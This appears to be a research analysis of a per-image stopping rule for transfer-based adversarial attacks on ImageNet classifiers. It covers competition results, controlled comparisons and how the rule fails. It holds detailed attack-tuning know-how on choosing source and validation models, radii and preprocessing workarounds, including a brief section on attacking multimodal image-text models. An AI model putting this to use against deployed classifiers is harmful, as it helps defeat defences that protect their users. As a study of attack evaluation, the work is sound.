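The rule beats every fixed radius when ε₀ is 20, but a fixed radius of 16 beats the rule when ε₀ is 40, because a larger ε₀ gives failures more weight relative to the size of the change. The tester should therefore choose ε₀ before the test, perhaps as the largest change they would accept in an image, and publish the curves as well as the score.

Scionis and colleagues show how much a ranking of defended classifiers can depend on the perturbation size. They ranked models at ten sizes using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. To rank models without choosing a size, they propose the Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under each model's curve by the area under a "defense frontier" that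 uses the most robust model in the pool for each image. The index still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms.

Cinà and colleagues score attacks one at a time and give each the same number of passes. Scionis and colleagues improve on this by dividing a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes among several attacks and keeping the smallest successful change for each image. They chose the division on 17 models and tested it on 13 others, and the average optimality of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. A budget-choosing rule needs the same separation between the models used for tuning and the final targets.

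A better attack can lower a model's curve but never raise it, because measured distances are only upper bounds on the true minimum. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computing time. After 4,000 passes, one model's curve lay entirely below that of a second model attacked with 12,000 passes, so attacking the first model further could not rank it above the second.

The optimality score is only as reliable as the pool of attacks used to build its reference curve, and Scionis and colleagues' pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks. If a stopping rule were compared only with other attacks on the same training models, it could score close to 1 while making changes several times the minimum distance, because all of these attacks share the same imperfect directions. Plotting a white-box attack on the target in the same graph would show how far the rule's changes exceed the minimum.

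## What the competition and the controlled comparisons found

The stopping rule has had two main tests. In 2021 its inventors entered it in a public competition, where the organisers ran the code and people judged the images. The inventors also compared it with fixed-budget attacks in their own experiments, where they chose the models and settings.

### The three stages of the competition

Alibaba's security team and Tsinghua University organised the competition. Contestants had to alter ImageNet photographs so that hidden classifiers misclassified them while people still recognised the object. The rules set no limit on the norm of the changes. Chen and colleagues, who include the organisers, chose 15,000 photographs, 15 from each class, that the target models classified correctly. They used 5,000 in each of three stages.

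In the first two stages, the teams altered the images themselves and submitted them. The organisers replaced all three target models between these stages, and the second stage lasted only seven days. As a mild defence, the targets padded and blurred each image before classifying it. A program scored each submission by multiplying its success rate by two measures of image quality. One compared the overall statistics of the altered and original sets, and the other compared each image with its original.

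Teams got regular feedback on their scores. Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021), the competition's web page, describes a leaderboard updated hourly and a limit of five submissions a day per team. A team could therefore have up to 35 submissions scored in the second stage alone.

Twenty teams reached the final, ten on their scores and ten that experts picked from the next group. They handed in their code, and the organisers ran it on 5,000 private images. Five people judged whether each successful image still showed the same thing as the original, and five people rated its quality on five levels. The final score was

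$$\text{score} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{fools the target}} s_i \cdot \frac{q_i}{5}$$

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if most judges thought the meaning had survived and 0 otherwise, and *q*ᵢ is the average quality rating. The maximum score was 5,000 points. The organisers' written scale runs from 1 for the best quality to 5 for the worst, so they must have reversed it before adding up the points.

Liu, Zhang and Zhang won with 2210 points, about 4.5% more than the runner-up's 2114. Their entry ran DTMI-FGSM under the stopping rule, with η = 0.01, eight training networks, eight validation networks and radii from 4 to 64. Liu and colleagues describe this as first place among 1,559 teams, the number listed on the competition page, but Chen and colleagues received 3,007 submissions from only about a hundred of those teams.

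### Success and image quality in the final

The organisers published no list of success rates for the final, but the scores make it possible to derive some of them. The winning team divided each final score by 1,000 times the success rate to get an average quality score, which can be at most 5. Their own was 2.85, so their success rate must have been

$$\frac{2210}{1000 \times 2.85} \approx 77.5\%$$

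The winning entry therefore fooled the target on about 3,900 images and failed on about 1,100, even though its perturbations could reach a radius of 64.

The winners also report that their quality score was 23.91% higher than the runner-up's, which they give as 2.3. But 2.3 appears to be the fifth-placed team's score. That team reported a success rate of 78.38%, which with its 1805 points gives a quality score of 2.30.

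A chart in the workshop paper by Liu and colleagues helps to identify the real runner-up's score, because it gives the top six quality scores as 2.85, 2.3, 2.26, 2.15, 2.1 and 1.9. The fourth-placed team's reported success rate corresponds to the 1.9. A score of 2.1 would put the runner-up's success rate above 100%, which leaves 2.15 or 2.26. A score of 2.15 is more likely, because it would give the runner-up the highest success rate in the final, at 98.3%, and the fourth-placed team said its own 95.48% was the second highest. A score of 2.26 would give the runner-up a rate of 93.5%, and the highest rate would have to belong to a team outside the top six.

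| Place | How the attack limited the change | Score | Success rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stopping rule, radii from 4 to 64 | 2210 | 77.5% (derived) | 2.85 |
| 2 | Edits to the image's frequencies, no radius | 2114 | 98.3% or 93.5% (derived) | 2.15 or 2.26 |
| 3 | Penalty for visible changes | 1861 | 82% to 89% (derived) | 2.10 to 2.26 |
| 4 | Fixed radius of 32 | 1816 | 95.5% | 1.90 (derived) |
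| 5 | Fixed radius of 16 | 1805 | 78.4% | 2.30 |

The winning entry came first because of its image quality. The runner-up fooled the target on 800 to 1,000 more images but earned fewer points for each. This doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' explanation of the runner-up's result, that most of its images looked good. The quality score depends on meaning as well as appearance, because an image whose meaning had changed scored zero.

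The fifth-placed entry is the most useful to compare with the winner because it used the same three additions to FGSM (momentum, random resizing and blurred gradients) but with a fixed radius of 16. The two entries had almost the same success rate, but the winner's quality score was 24% higher, as would be expected if the stopping rule gave the easy images less noise. However, the entries also differed in other ways. The fifth-placed team ran 100 steps, rotated the images at random and attacked eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. The winning team had sixteen networks in all.

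The fourth and fifth entries also give a rough idea of how steeply the judges penalised noise. The quality score was only 17% lower at a radius of 32 than at 16, whereas a reward of 1/ε would have halved. The attacks also differed in their use of momentum, which the fourth-placed team left out because it made the noise easier to see. Even so, the judges' scores probably fell much more slowly than 1/ε over this range.

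The competition therefore gives good evidence that an attack built around the rule can beat other complete attacks when people score the images. It does not show how much of the win came from the rule, because the organisers report no run of the winning code with a single fixed radius. They also don't name the final's target model. If it was one of the second-stage models, the teams had already had feedback on it.

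The second-stage results support the winner's advantage in image quality. Dividing the machine score by the success rate gives the product of the two quality measures, which was 0.91 for the winning team and at most 0.83 for the other four teams in the top five. The winning team also had the highest second-stage success rate of the five, 82.8% compared with 80.0% for the next two. The team may have changed its entry before the final, though.

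### The controlled comparisons

In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the target model. The training models were Swin-B, ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-50, and the validation models were ViT-B, ResNeXt-50 and Inception-v3. The researchers compared each of six attacks under the stopping rule and under a fixed budget.

Four of the attacks change pixel values directly. The simplest uses only random resizing, and the others add the blur, then momentum, or a technique called Admix, which blends in pictures from other classes before computing the gradient. The other two change an image's style by passing it through a neural network, rescaling the mean and spread of the network's internal features, and turning the result back into an image with altered colours and textures. For these attacks, the size of the change is the largest factor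 by which the attack stretches or shrinks the features, so an unaltered image has a size of 1 and a reward of 1.

The table gives each method at the setting with its highest total score.

| Attack | Success, fixed | Success, rule | Reward, fixed | Reward, rule | Total, fixed | Total, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing (DI-FGSM) | 61.1% | 69.4% | 0.0759 | 0.0819 | 4.64% | 5.68% |
| Resizing and blur (DTI-FGSM) | 57.3% | 67.9% | 0.1101 | 0.1176 | 6.31% | 7.98% |
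| The same with momentum (DTMI-FGSM) | 63.9% | 69.4% | 0.1147 | 0.1358 | 7.33% | 9.42% |
| Admix with resizing and blur | 68.1% | 82.5% | 0.1248 | 0.1299 | 8.50% | 10.72% |
| Style change (DI-FSA) | 48.3% | 50.4% | 0.5328 | 0.5541 | 25.73% | 27.93% |
| Style change with momentum (DMI-FSA) | 51.3% | 58.3% | 0.5616 | 0.5355 | 28.81% | 31.32% |

The published total for the fixed DTI-FGSM attack is 5.68%, but its success rate and reward multiply to 6.31%. The published total may be a copying error, since it is the same as the total for DI-FGSM with the rule. This report uses 6.31%, which means the rule improves the attack's score by 26% instead of 40%.

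The rule raised the total score in every row, by 22% to 29% for the pixel attacks and by about 9% for the style attacks. For DTMI-FGSM, the harmonic mean radius (the reciprocal of the average of 1/ε), calculated from the reward, fell from about 8.7 with the fixed budget to 7.4 with the rule. For Admix, the radius fell only from 8.0 to 7.7, and nearly all the improvement came from fooling the target more often.

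In the last row, the reward fell. The successful images had a typical style factor of 1.87 with the rule and 1.78 without it, so here the rule made larger changes and scored higher only because more images succeeded. Most of this attack's success comes from other techniques. The original style attack, at a fixed factor of 3, fooled the target 12.4% of the time. Random resizing and momentum raised this to 51.3%, even with a smaller fixed budget, and the rule added another 7 points.

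The gains are unlikely to be due to chance in which photographs were chosen. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each DTMI-FGSM total is only about 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, and the rule improved the score by 2.1 points. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times on each of three divisions of the models, the totals had standard deviations of at most 0.21 points.

Those repeats also show that the improvement takes different forms. Dividing each total score by its reward gives the success rate:

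| Training models | Success, fixed | Success, rule | Harmonic mean radius, fixed | Harmonic mean radius, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50, Inception-v3 | 80% | 80% | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Swin-B, ResNeXt-101, ResNet-50 | 64% | 67% | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| ViT-B, Swin-B, ResNeXt-101 | 50% | 64% | 7.9 | 7.7 |

With the first group, the rule fooled the target as often as the fixed budget did and used smaller changes. With the third group, it fooled the target much more often, using changes of about the same size. How much the rule helps therefore depends on the group and on whether success or small changes matter more.

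### What the 1/ε reward hides

A harmonic mean gives small radii a lot of weight, which favours any method that varies the radius. Suppose one attack succeeds on half its images at radius 4 and on the other half at radius 16. Its average radius is 10, and its average reward is 0.156. An attack with a fixed radius of 6.4 would get the same reward, even though it makes smaller changes on average.

The two most striking numbers in the comparison describe nearly the same result. Liu and colleagues report that, at a reward of 0.115, the rule fooled the target up to 16.1 percentage points more often than fixed-budget DTMI-FGSM, and that, at a success rate of 80%, the rule's reward was up to 43.35% higher. At a reward of about 0.115, the rule fooled the target about 80% of the time, and the fixed attack needed a radius of about 12.5 to reach the same success rate.

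The rule's harmonic mean radius at that point was 8.7, which looks far smaller than 12.5, but the paper does not give the distribution of radii. If the successful images were spread evenly over 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, the average reward would be 0.114, almost exactly the reported value, but the ordinary average radius would be 12. The rule would then have lowered the radius by only half a level per image on average. If the successes had clustered at 8 and 12, the ordinary average would be about 9, and the radius would be well below 12.5 by either measure.

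The reward also excludes images on which the attack failed. Under the rule, these probably include many that reached radius 20 because the attack didn't fool the validation model either. A fixed attack uses the same radius whether it succeeds or fails. Publishing the number of images that stopped at each radius, with successes and failures listed separately, would settle both questions.

There is a reasonable case for valuing a mixture of radii, since an image at radius 4 may look untouched while images at 12 and 20 may both look noisy. The competition provides some support for this, because the judges, using their own scale, preferred the winner's images to those of the fixed attack with a similar success rate. However, the 43% figure depends heavily on the choice of reward.

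The same choice makes very small fixed budgets attractive. A fixed attack at radius 4 would need to fool the target only 38% of the time to match the rule's total score of 9.42%. The workshop paper's chart covers rewards from about 0.06 to 0.16, which correspond to fixed radii of roughly 6 to 17. The fixed attack scored best at radius 8.7, inside that range, so radius 4 probably does worse, though this would be easy to check.

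### Tuning, baselines and other targets

Liu and colleagues chose η using the target's responses, which an attacker without access to the target could not do. They say this took few queries because the similarity between the models already suggests a rough value. The table also shows the fixed attack at the radius that worked best on the target, so both attacks benefited from tuning.

The choice of target may also have helped the rule. The target, Inception-ResNet-v2, is closely related to Inception-v3, which was in the validation group. Examples built on Inception-v3 fooled the target more often than examples built on any of the other five source models. A validation group without such a closely related model might be less reliable for deciding when to stop.

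Liu and colleagues also tested the images they had tuned for Inception-ResNet-v2 on networks that played no part in choosing the threshold. The DTMI-FGSM images fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 69.4% of the time but only reduced the accuracy of a large Swin transformer from 99.1% to 66.6%, even though a smaller Swin was one of the training models. They reduced a large EfficientNet's accuracy from 99.5% to 81.3%. With Admix, the accuracies fell to 58.7% and 78.6%. An attack that does well on the target used for tuning can therefore be much weaker on other networks. The paper gives no fixed-budget results for the same attacks, so it's unclear whether the rule still beats a fixed budget on such targets.

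The attacks were also not quite equal in length. To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues gave the fixed attack extra steps, so that its step sizes added up to the same total as under the rule and it could move each pixel as far. It still computed fewer gradients, taking 15 steps at radius 8 where the rule would have taken 20, and 30 steps at radius 20 where the rule would have taken 50. This may or may not have hurt it, because additional steps sometimes make transfer worse.

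A bigger concern is that the fixed attack appears to have used only the training models, since its score changes when the same six models are split differently.

Nobody has published the result of a fixed-budget attack on all six models, but we can calculate the success rate it would need. At a radius of 8.7, it would have to fool the target 82% of the time to match the rule's 9.42%. That seems within reach, since a fixed attack on only ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 succeeded about 80% of the time at a radius of 9.3. Matching the rule's best result, the 11.6% it reached when it trained on those three networks, would be harder, because the six-model attack would need a success rate of 81% at radius 7 or 93% at radius 8. The rule might therefore keep its advantage only if the models are divided well.

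### Independent runs

Only one other group appears to have run the method as intended, and it tested the style-change version. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for measuring whether people notice adversarial changes. The group ran the style attack with momentum under the stopping rule on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, using the original default settings and source models. Only 108 of the images (3.6%) fooled the target, an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

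Fifty people then rated those 108 images and a set of real photographs on a scale from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". The altered images averaged −0.52 and the real ones +0.49, a gap of 1.01. Fazlija and colleagues count a change as imperceptible only if the gap is no more than 0.2, so the attack failed that test. Its images were still harder to recognise as altered than most. The gap averaged about 2.1 across the six other attacks in the study, all of which had full access to the target.

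The success rate may be low because the target had a strong defence and Fazlija and colleagues deliberately chose photographs that it classified correctly and with high confidence. They ran no fixed-budget version of the attack, so it is unclear whether the stopping rule improved the results, made them worse or had no effect.

Other published tests don't fill the gap. Wu and colleagues' version of the method used the target model to choose each image, and standard benchmarks usually set the radius in advance. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* meets one condition of a fair test by using 5,000 photographs that all its target models classify correctly. But it compares all ℓ∞ attacks at a fixed limit of 8/255, so stopping at 4/255 doesn't improve an attack's score. Zheng and colleagues also compare attacks at one radius at a time.

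A replication would need little new work, because Liu and colleagues have released their code and the weights of all ten networks in their experiments are public. The most informative addition would be a fixed-budget attack on all six source models, with the attack's radius and the rule's threshold both chosen without using the target model.

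## How the procedure fails and how the failure shows

After the attack, the attacker has a radius for each image and the validation model's probability for the true class at every radius tried. Some failures of the stopping rule are visible in these numbers. The attacker can find the rest only by testing the images on a stand-in for the target, a source model kept out of the attack.

In the table, "measured" means a published experiment shows the effect, and "argued" means the effect follows from how the rule works or from experiments on other attacks.

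| Failure | Visible sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | Most images stop at the smallest radius, and a pretend target still gets them right | Argued, from measured transfer rates |
| Overspending | Most images stop at large radii, though pretend targets failed at smaller ones | Argued, from measured transfer rates |
| A target unlike every source model | None | Measured |
| Hidden preprocessing | None, until the attacker preprocesses the images too | Partly measured |
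| Chance stops | The validation probability rises again at the next radius | Argued |
| Success that comes and goes | A pretend target fails at one radius and recovers at a larger one | Argued |
| No stop at all | Largest radius, with the probability still above η | Follows from the algorithm |
| A small change that people notice | Viewers pick out the altered images | Measured |

Nobody appears to have counted how often each failure happens under the rule. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, 30.6% of the DTMI-FGSM images made using the rule did not fool the target, but that figure covers failures with several causes.

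### Stopping too early

The more the validation model resembles the training models, the less the attacker can learn from its mistakes about any other model. If the two are the same, the procedure stops at the first radius for nearly every image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of projected gradient descent (PGD), a plain iterated attack, on an ordinary ResNet-50 at a radius of 4. The test used 500 photographs that all the models under comparison classified correctly. Every altered image fooled the ResNet-50, but on average only 2.8% fooled three networks of other designs. The best of the seven attacks tested reached 14.3%. An attacker who used this ResNet-50 for both training and validation would probably stop at 4 on almost every image and fail on most of them.

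Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the same failure. In Liu and colleagues' transfer rates, examples built on ResNet-50 fooled ResNeXt-50 93% of the time and ViT-B 43% of the time, so at least 93 − 43 = 50% of the examples fooled ResNeXt-50 but not ViT-B. If an attacker used ResNeXt-50 as the validation model and ViT-B as the target, a wrong label from the validation model would mislead them on at least half the images at that radius. A low threshold would catch some of these cases.

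When many images end up at the smallest radius, the rule may have stopped too early, or the images may be easy to attack, as the medical images in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* probably were. A pretend target from another family separates the two explanations, since it also misclassifies easy images. If it still classifies the images correctly, the attacker can lower η or choose a division of the source models with a lower partition loss.

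The attack can also stop early because the validation model misclassifies the unaltered photograph. Its probability for the true class may then be below η before the attack begins. This matters most for adversarially trained networks, which learn from both adversarial and ordinary examples and usually lose some accuracy by doing so. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 photographs that their ordinary source models classified almost perfectly, but five adversarially trained networks classified only 66.9% to 80.3% of them correctly. With one of these networks as the only validation model, the attack could stop at radius 4 on up to a third of the images because of these mistakes. The attacker can check for this by running the validation model on the original photograph, and can leave that network out for any image it misclassifies.

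### Spending more than the target requires

The opposite failure occurs when the validation model is harder to fool than the target. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, describe the mechanism for the source model, on which the attack is built. A robust source model is fooled only by a large change, which also fools any weaker target. The success rate looks excellent, although a much smaller change might have been enough. A weak source model is fooled by a small change that leaves a robust target unaffected. The same reasoning applies to the validation model, because it determines the size of the change under the stopping rule.

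Examples that Liu and colleagues built on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 76% of the time, but fooled an adversarially trained version of the same network only 12% of the time. If the attacker targeted the ordinary network and used the adversarially trained one as the validation model, at least 64% of the images would fool the target at that radius while the validation model still classified them correctly. For these images, the attack would continue to a larger radius than necessary unless the validation model's probability for the true class was already below η.

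Using a larger radius than necessary loses less reward than failing to fool the target, but the losses add up. An image that fools the target at radius 4 but continues to 20 earns only a fifth of the reward it would have earned at 4. To detect this, the attacker can save the image from every radius and count how often the pretend targets were already fooled at a smaller radius than the one where the rule stopped. If this is common for most pretend targets, a higher threshold would reduce the noise at little risk.

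When the validation model is an average of several networks, one resistant network can be enough to keep the attack going. With three networks and η = 0.01, this happens if that network gives the true class a probability above 0.03, even if the other two give it zero. Using the median probability instead would remove that network's influence, but it would also remove a useful warning if the target resembled that network.

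### A target unlike every source model

The clearest measured failure comes from Liu and colleagues' own tests on adversarially trained networks. They built all the images on ordinary networks, used ordinary networks for validation and tuned the threshold for an ordinary target. The table gives the accuracy of five adversarially trained networks under attack. The third column is for an attack with full access to the network, limited to a radius of 4, and the last two are for the original style attack and the improved version under the stopping rule.

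| Network | Unaltered | Full access, radius 4 | Rule, DTMI-FGSM | Original style attack | Rule, style changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 66.9% | 35.7% | 64.7% | 59.3% | 28.5% |
| Free adversarial training | 77.3% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 68.4% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 67.6% | 39.0% | 65.1% | 61.2% | 37.4% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 72.2% | 41.8% | 70.7% | 65.2% | 40.3% |
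| ResNeXt-101 with denoising | 80.3% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 73.8% | 47.8% |

The ℓ∞ examples chosen by the rule lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, although their radii could reach 20. The attack with full access lowered it by 28 to 37 points at a radius of 4. The transferred perturbations were therefore large enough to do far more damage, but they pointed in the wrong direction. Stopping at a different radius on the same list would probably have helped little.

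Style changes lowered accuracy by 30 to 42 points. The kind of change clearly mattered, but this comparison does not control for size, because a style change has no limit on how far it can move a pixel value. The original style attack is a better check on size. It allowed a factor of 3 for every image and lowered accuracy by only 6 to 9 points. The improved version did much more harm, although it typically needed a factor of about 1.9 to fool the target for which Liu and colleagues had tuned it.

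Style changes don't work best against every target, either. One network in the same tests had been trained on images that were heavily altered but kept their meaning. Style changes reduced its accuracy from 96.1% to 63.2%, while DTMI-FGSM reduced it to 58.9% and Admix to 41.4%. How well each kind of change works seems to depend on what the target was trained on.

The attacker gets no warning of this failure, because the validation models' confidence falls at moderate radii and the rule stops as usual, even though the target still gives the right answer. Only a pretend target of the right type would reveal the problem.

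Wang and colleagues suggest why ordinary networks are poor guides to robust ones. They mapped the pixels that each model's loss is sensitive to. For robust classifiers, these pixels clustered on the photographed object and were in similar places across architectures. The maps for ordinary classifiers were noisy and agreed poorly with one another. A perturbation built on an ordinary network therefore probably uses much of its budget on pixels that have little effect on a robust target.

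Mismatch is also common among networks without such training. Maho and colleagues tested 48 models on 100 photographs. They took the direction of the change from one source model and assumed an oracle that finds the shortest distance along it at which the target fails, so no stopping rule could do better with the same direction. Still, the average result across source models was worse than that of an attack that starts without a source model and sends the target 2,000 queries. With the best source for each image, the result was about halfway between the query attack and an attack with full access. These tests used one source model at a time, and averaging several should give less variable results, but they show that even perfect stopping cannot make up for a poor direction.

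### Robust training on one side only

Several recent studies tested cases where only the attacker or only the defender uses adversarially trained models. The table compares attacks from ordinary and robust source models on robust targets. The rows use different measures, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Radius | Measure | Ordinary source | Robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
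| *Defense That Attacks*, ImageNet | 16 | Target accuracy that remains | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ImageNet | 4 | Added errors, average of nine attacks | 1.7 points | 4.2 points |
| The same, CIFAR-10 | 8 | Added errors, average of nine attacks | 2.5 points | 9.0 points |
| Wang and colleagues, PGD | 4 | Transfer success rate | 0.4% | 5.8% |

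In the last row, the 0.4% is for a pair of ResNet-50 networks that differ in robust training, while the 5.8% is an average over pairs of robust networks with different architectures. Sharing an architecture helped the attacker less than sharing the type of training. In all four rows, robust source models work better against robust targets. At a radius of 4, though, attacks rarely succeed even when both models are robust. Even with full access to the robust ResNet-50, PGD fooled it only 32.2% of the time at that radius.

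The studies disagree about ordinary targets. In *Defense That Attacks*, robust sources did better against them as well, reducing their accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary sources. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, robust sources did much worse on ImageNet, adding about 8 percentage points of error, compared with 33 for ordinary sources. The most likely reason is the radius, which was 16 in the first study and 4 in the second. Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. PGD on a robust Swin-B at a radius of 16 fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time, while PGD on a robust ResNet-50 at a radius of 4 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time.

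Wang and colleagues warn that attacks may succeed at a radius of 16 because they damage the image, in which case many models could fail without sharing a weakness. But size alone can't explain their own figure, because PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 used the same radius and averaged only 6.2%. The robust network's perturbation must have disturbed something that the other networks also rely on.

When the target's type is unknown, these results favour including both ordinary and robust models in both the training and validation groups of the stopping rule. A training group of only robust models would probably do badly at the small radii where the rule is meant to stop. A validation group of only ordinary models would not show that a robust target was still correct. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* also treats the choice as a game in which the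 defender picks an ordinary or a robust target and the attacker picks an ordinary or a robust source. Telling the attacker which type the defender had chosen raised the error by at most about one percentage point, because a defender who expects attacks usually picks a robust model.

### Other data and other kinds of model

Models can differ in training data as well as training method. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark of networks that recognise manipulated faces, reports attack success of around 50% when attacker and defender used different datasets, which is lower than with matching data but still high. Adversarial training helped the detectors less under that mismatch and sometimes made them less robust. Most published ImageNet classifiers share their main training data, so a validation group drawn from them can't test the effect of different training data.

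A commercial model that takes both images and text is even less like the attacker's classifiers. Yuan and colleagues' targeted attack on multimodal models succeeded more often as the radius grew, but their average success rates do not show whether a held-out model could have chosen the radius for each image. The rule would also need a new stopping condition, because such a model answers in words and may not give a probability for the true class. A natural substitute is the probability that an open image-and-text model assigns to the correct answer.

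A validation model with the same language component as the target may still be a poor guide if its image encoder differs. Wang and colleagues changed only the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, and found that examples built with the ordinary encoder transferred poorly to robust encoders, as with classifiers.

### Hidden preprocessing

Many systems resize, compress or filter an image before classifying it. If the attacker's validation model receives the unprocessed image, it sees a different perturbation from the one that reaches the target. A filter that replaces each value with the average of a 5-by-5 neighbourhood is a simple example. If the perturbation moves every value by 16 levels with random signs, the average change over 25 values is typically about

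$$\frac{16}{\sqrt{25}} = 3.2 \text{ levels}$$

If all 25 values move in the same direction, the filter leaves the change at 16. The blurred gradients in DTMI-FGSM make neighbouring values more likely to move together, so such a filter should weaken its perturbations less than it weakens random noise.

Saving the image can alter it slightly. At a radius of 4, each step of DTMI-FGSM is half a level, so a pixel value can end at 102.5. Saving to an ordinary 8-bit image file rounds this to a whole number. Rounding will seldom matter, but the attacker can rule out an effect by running the validation model on the saved file.

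Wang and colleagues tested eight hidden preprocessing defences, including an averaging filter, strong JPEG compression and several methods that use a diffusion model to remove noise. They built the examples through a ninth method, a fast diffusion purifier, at a radius of 4, and averaged each gradient over five random passes. The examples fooled the defended systems 80.4% of the time on average. This is good evidence that an attacker who prepares for preprocessing need not know the exact method. However, the attacker knew the classifier behind the defence, so the result provides little evidence about cases where both are hidden.

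Their results also show that examples built through weak filters transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion methods. This suggests that the attacker should put at least one strong method in front of the training models and another in front of the validation models, and average the validation probability over several random passes. If that probability rises sharply after the image is compressed or filtered, the original check overestimated how well the attack works.

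### Chance stops

The rule stops at the first radius that passes the check, so an image that needs a large radius gives the validation model several chances to be wrong. A false pass is a validation probability below η at a radius that is still too small for the target. If the chance of one is *q*ₖ at radius number *k*, and the chances are independent, the attack stops early with probability

$$1 - \prod_{k}(1-q_k)$$

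where the product covers all the radii that are too small. Take an image that needs a radius of 16 on the default list. The radii 4, 8 and 12 are too small, and with a 10% chance of a false pass at each, the result is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. An image that needs 8 has only one such radius and a 10% risk. Chance stops therefore fall mainly on the hard images.

Adding radii makes this worse if each new check has the same risk of a false pass. With the ten even radii from 2 to 20, an image that needs a radius of 16 could falsely pass at any of seven smaller radii, and the risk of at least one false pass is 52%.

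The chances are probably not independent, because every check uses the same photograph and validation model, and each run starts from the previous image. If the validation model passes the image at either all three radii or none, the total risk stays at 10%. In an intermediate case, the first check might have a 10% risk and each later one a 4% risk once the earlier checks have failed. The total is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.96² ≈ 17%. Katzir and Elovici found that perturbations of the same MNIST image transferred at similar rates, which suggests strong dependence. However, their perturbations lay close to the source model's boundary and did not grow from one radius to the next.

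The attacker can estimate *q*ₖ from saved images by taking, at each radius, the images on which a pretend target is still correct and computing the share with a validation probability below η. A simpler sign that the procedure stopped by chance is a validation probability that falls below η at one radius and rises above it at the next.

Using several validation models reduces the risk if their mistakes differ. If three independent networks each have a 10% risk of wrongly passing an image, and all three must pass it, the combined risk is 0.1% per radius and about 0.3% over three radii. Shared mistakes make this protection much weaker. If half of each network's false passes come from a weakness common to all three, the risk is about 5% per radius and 14% over three radii, which is still about half the risk with one network. Levy and colleagues successfully ranked examples with three held-out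 models, which suggests that such groups carry useful information, but their tests did not give one image repeated chances to pass.

Another remedy is to require two passes in a row and then return the image with either the larger or the smaller radius. The next table compares these versions for the image that needs a radius of 16, assuming that the target and the validation model always fail at 16 and 20. With dependent errors, the validation model passes the image at all three small radii or at none.

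| Version of the rule | Early stops, independent errors | Early stops, fully dependent errors | Average reward, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first pass | 27.1% | 10% | 0.046 |
| Two passes, return the larger image | 1.9% | 10% | 0.050 |
| Two passes, return the smaller image | 10.9% | 10% | 0.056 |

Returning the larger image is the safest choice, but it usually uses a radius of 20 when 16 would be enough. On an image that needs only 4, it would halve the reward. Returning the smaller image keeps most of the protection but requires one more attack run. Neither choice helps if the errors are fully dependent, because the second pass then repeats the first mistake. These figures are calculated, and an experiment on saved images could easily check them.

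### Success that comes and goes

Even a correct validation model can stop at a bad radius if the target misclassifies the image at radius 8 but classifies it correctly again at 12. If the validation model first passes the image at 12, the attacker returns an image that does not fool the target, despite having already produced one at 8 that would have.

Published average success rates mostly rise with the radius. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, going from 8 to 16 increased the number of transferred examples by more than 20%, while the number fooling the source model grew by less than 1%. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), all three attacks tested at radii from 1 to 40 also became more successful against a hidden ResNet-152 as the radius grew. But one-step FGSM became less successful against the source model at large radii. The paper attributes this to the attack's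 assumption that the decision boundary is straight, which fails over long distances. This is direct evidence that a larger step can overshoot, though iterated attacks reached 100% success on the same model.

Iterated attacks can also fail on a hidden model because of how different regions of the perturbation work together. Zhang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that a multi-step attack depends more on such combinations than a single-step attack and transfers less well. They trace this partly to the class that each network ranks second. An attack tends to push an image towards the class the source model ranks second, and another network may rank a different class second. The path an attack takes can also change the label the target gives. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the target labelled a photograph of a koala a wall clock after a fixed attack at radius 20, and a fox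 squirrel after an attack that used the stopping rule.

A tester can measure reversals by running the attack at every radius and counting, for each pretend target, the images that start to fool it as the radius grows and the images that stop fooling it. If very few images stop fooling it, this failure needs no remedy.

The attacker could instead look for perturbations that still work when the image changes slightly. Zheng and colleagues prove a bound on the loss against hidden models that includes a penalty for sharpness, meaning that small changes to the adversarial example can undo its effect. Their attack searches for flat regions, where neighbouring images also fool the source models. The stopping rule could use this idea by adding a little random noise to each candidate several times and stopping only if the validation probability stays below η. This would help when a candidate lies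 in a narrow region of misclassification, but not when the target's decision boundary is somewhere else entirely.

### No stop at all

If no radius passes the check, the rule returns the image from the largest one, so the hardest images get the most noise and many may still fail. The final radii alone don't show which images never passed, because an image that passed at the largest radius, 20, has the same entry as one that never did. The attacker should also record the final validation probability.

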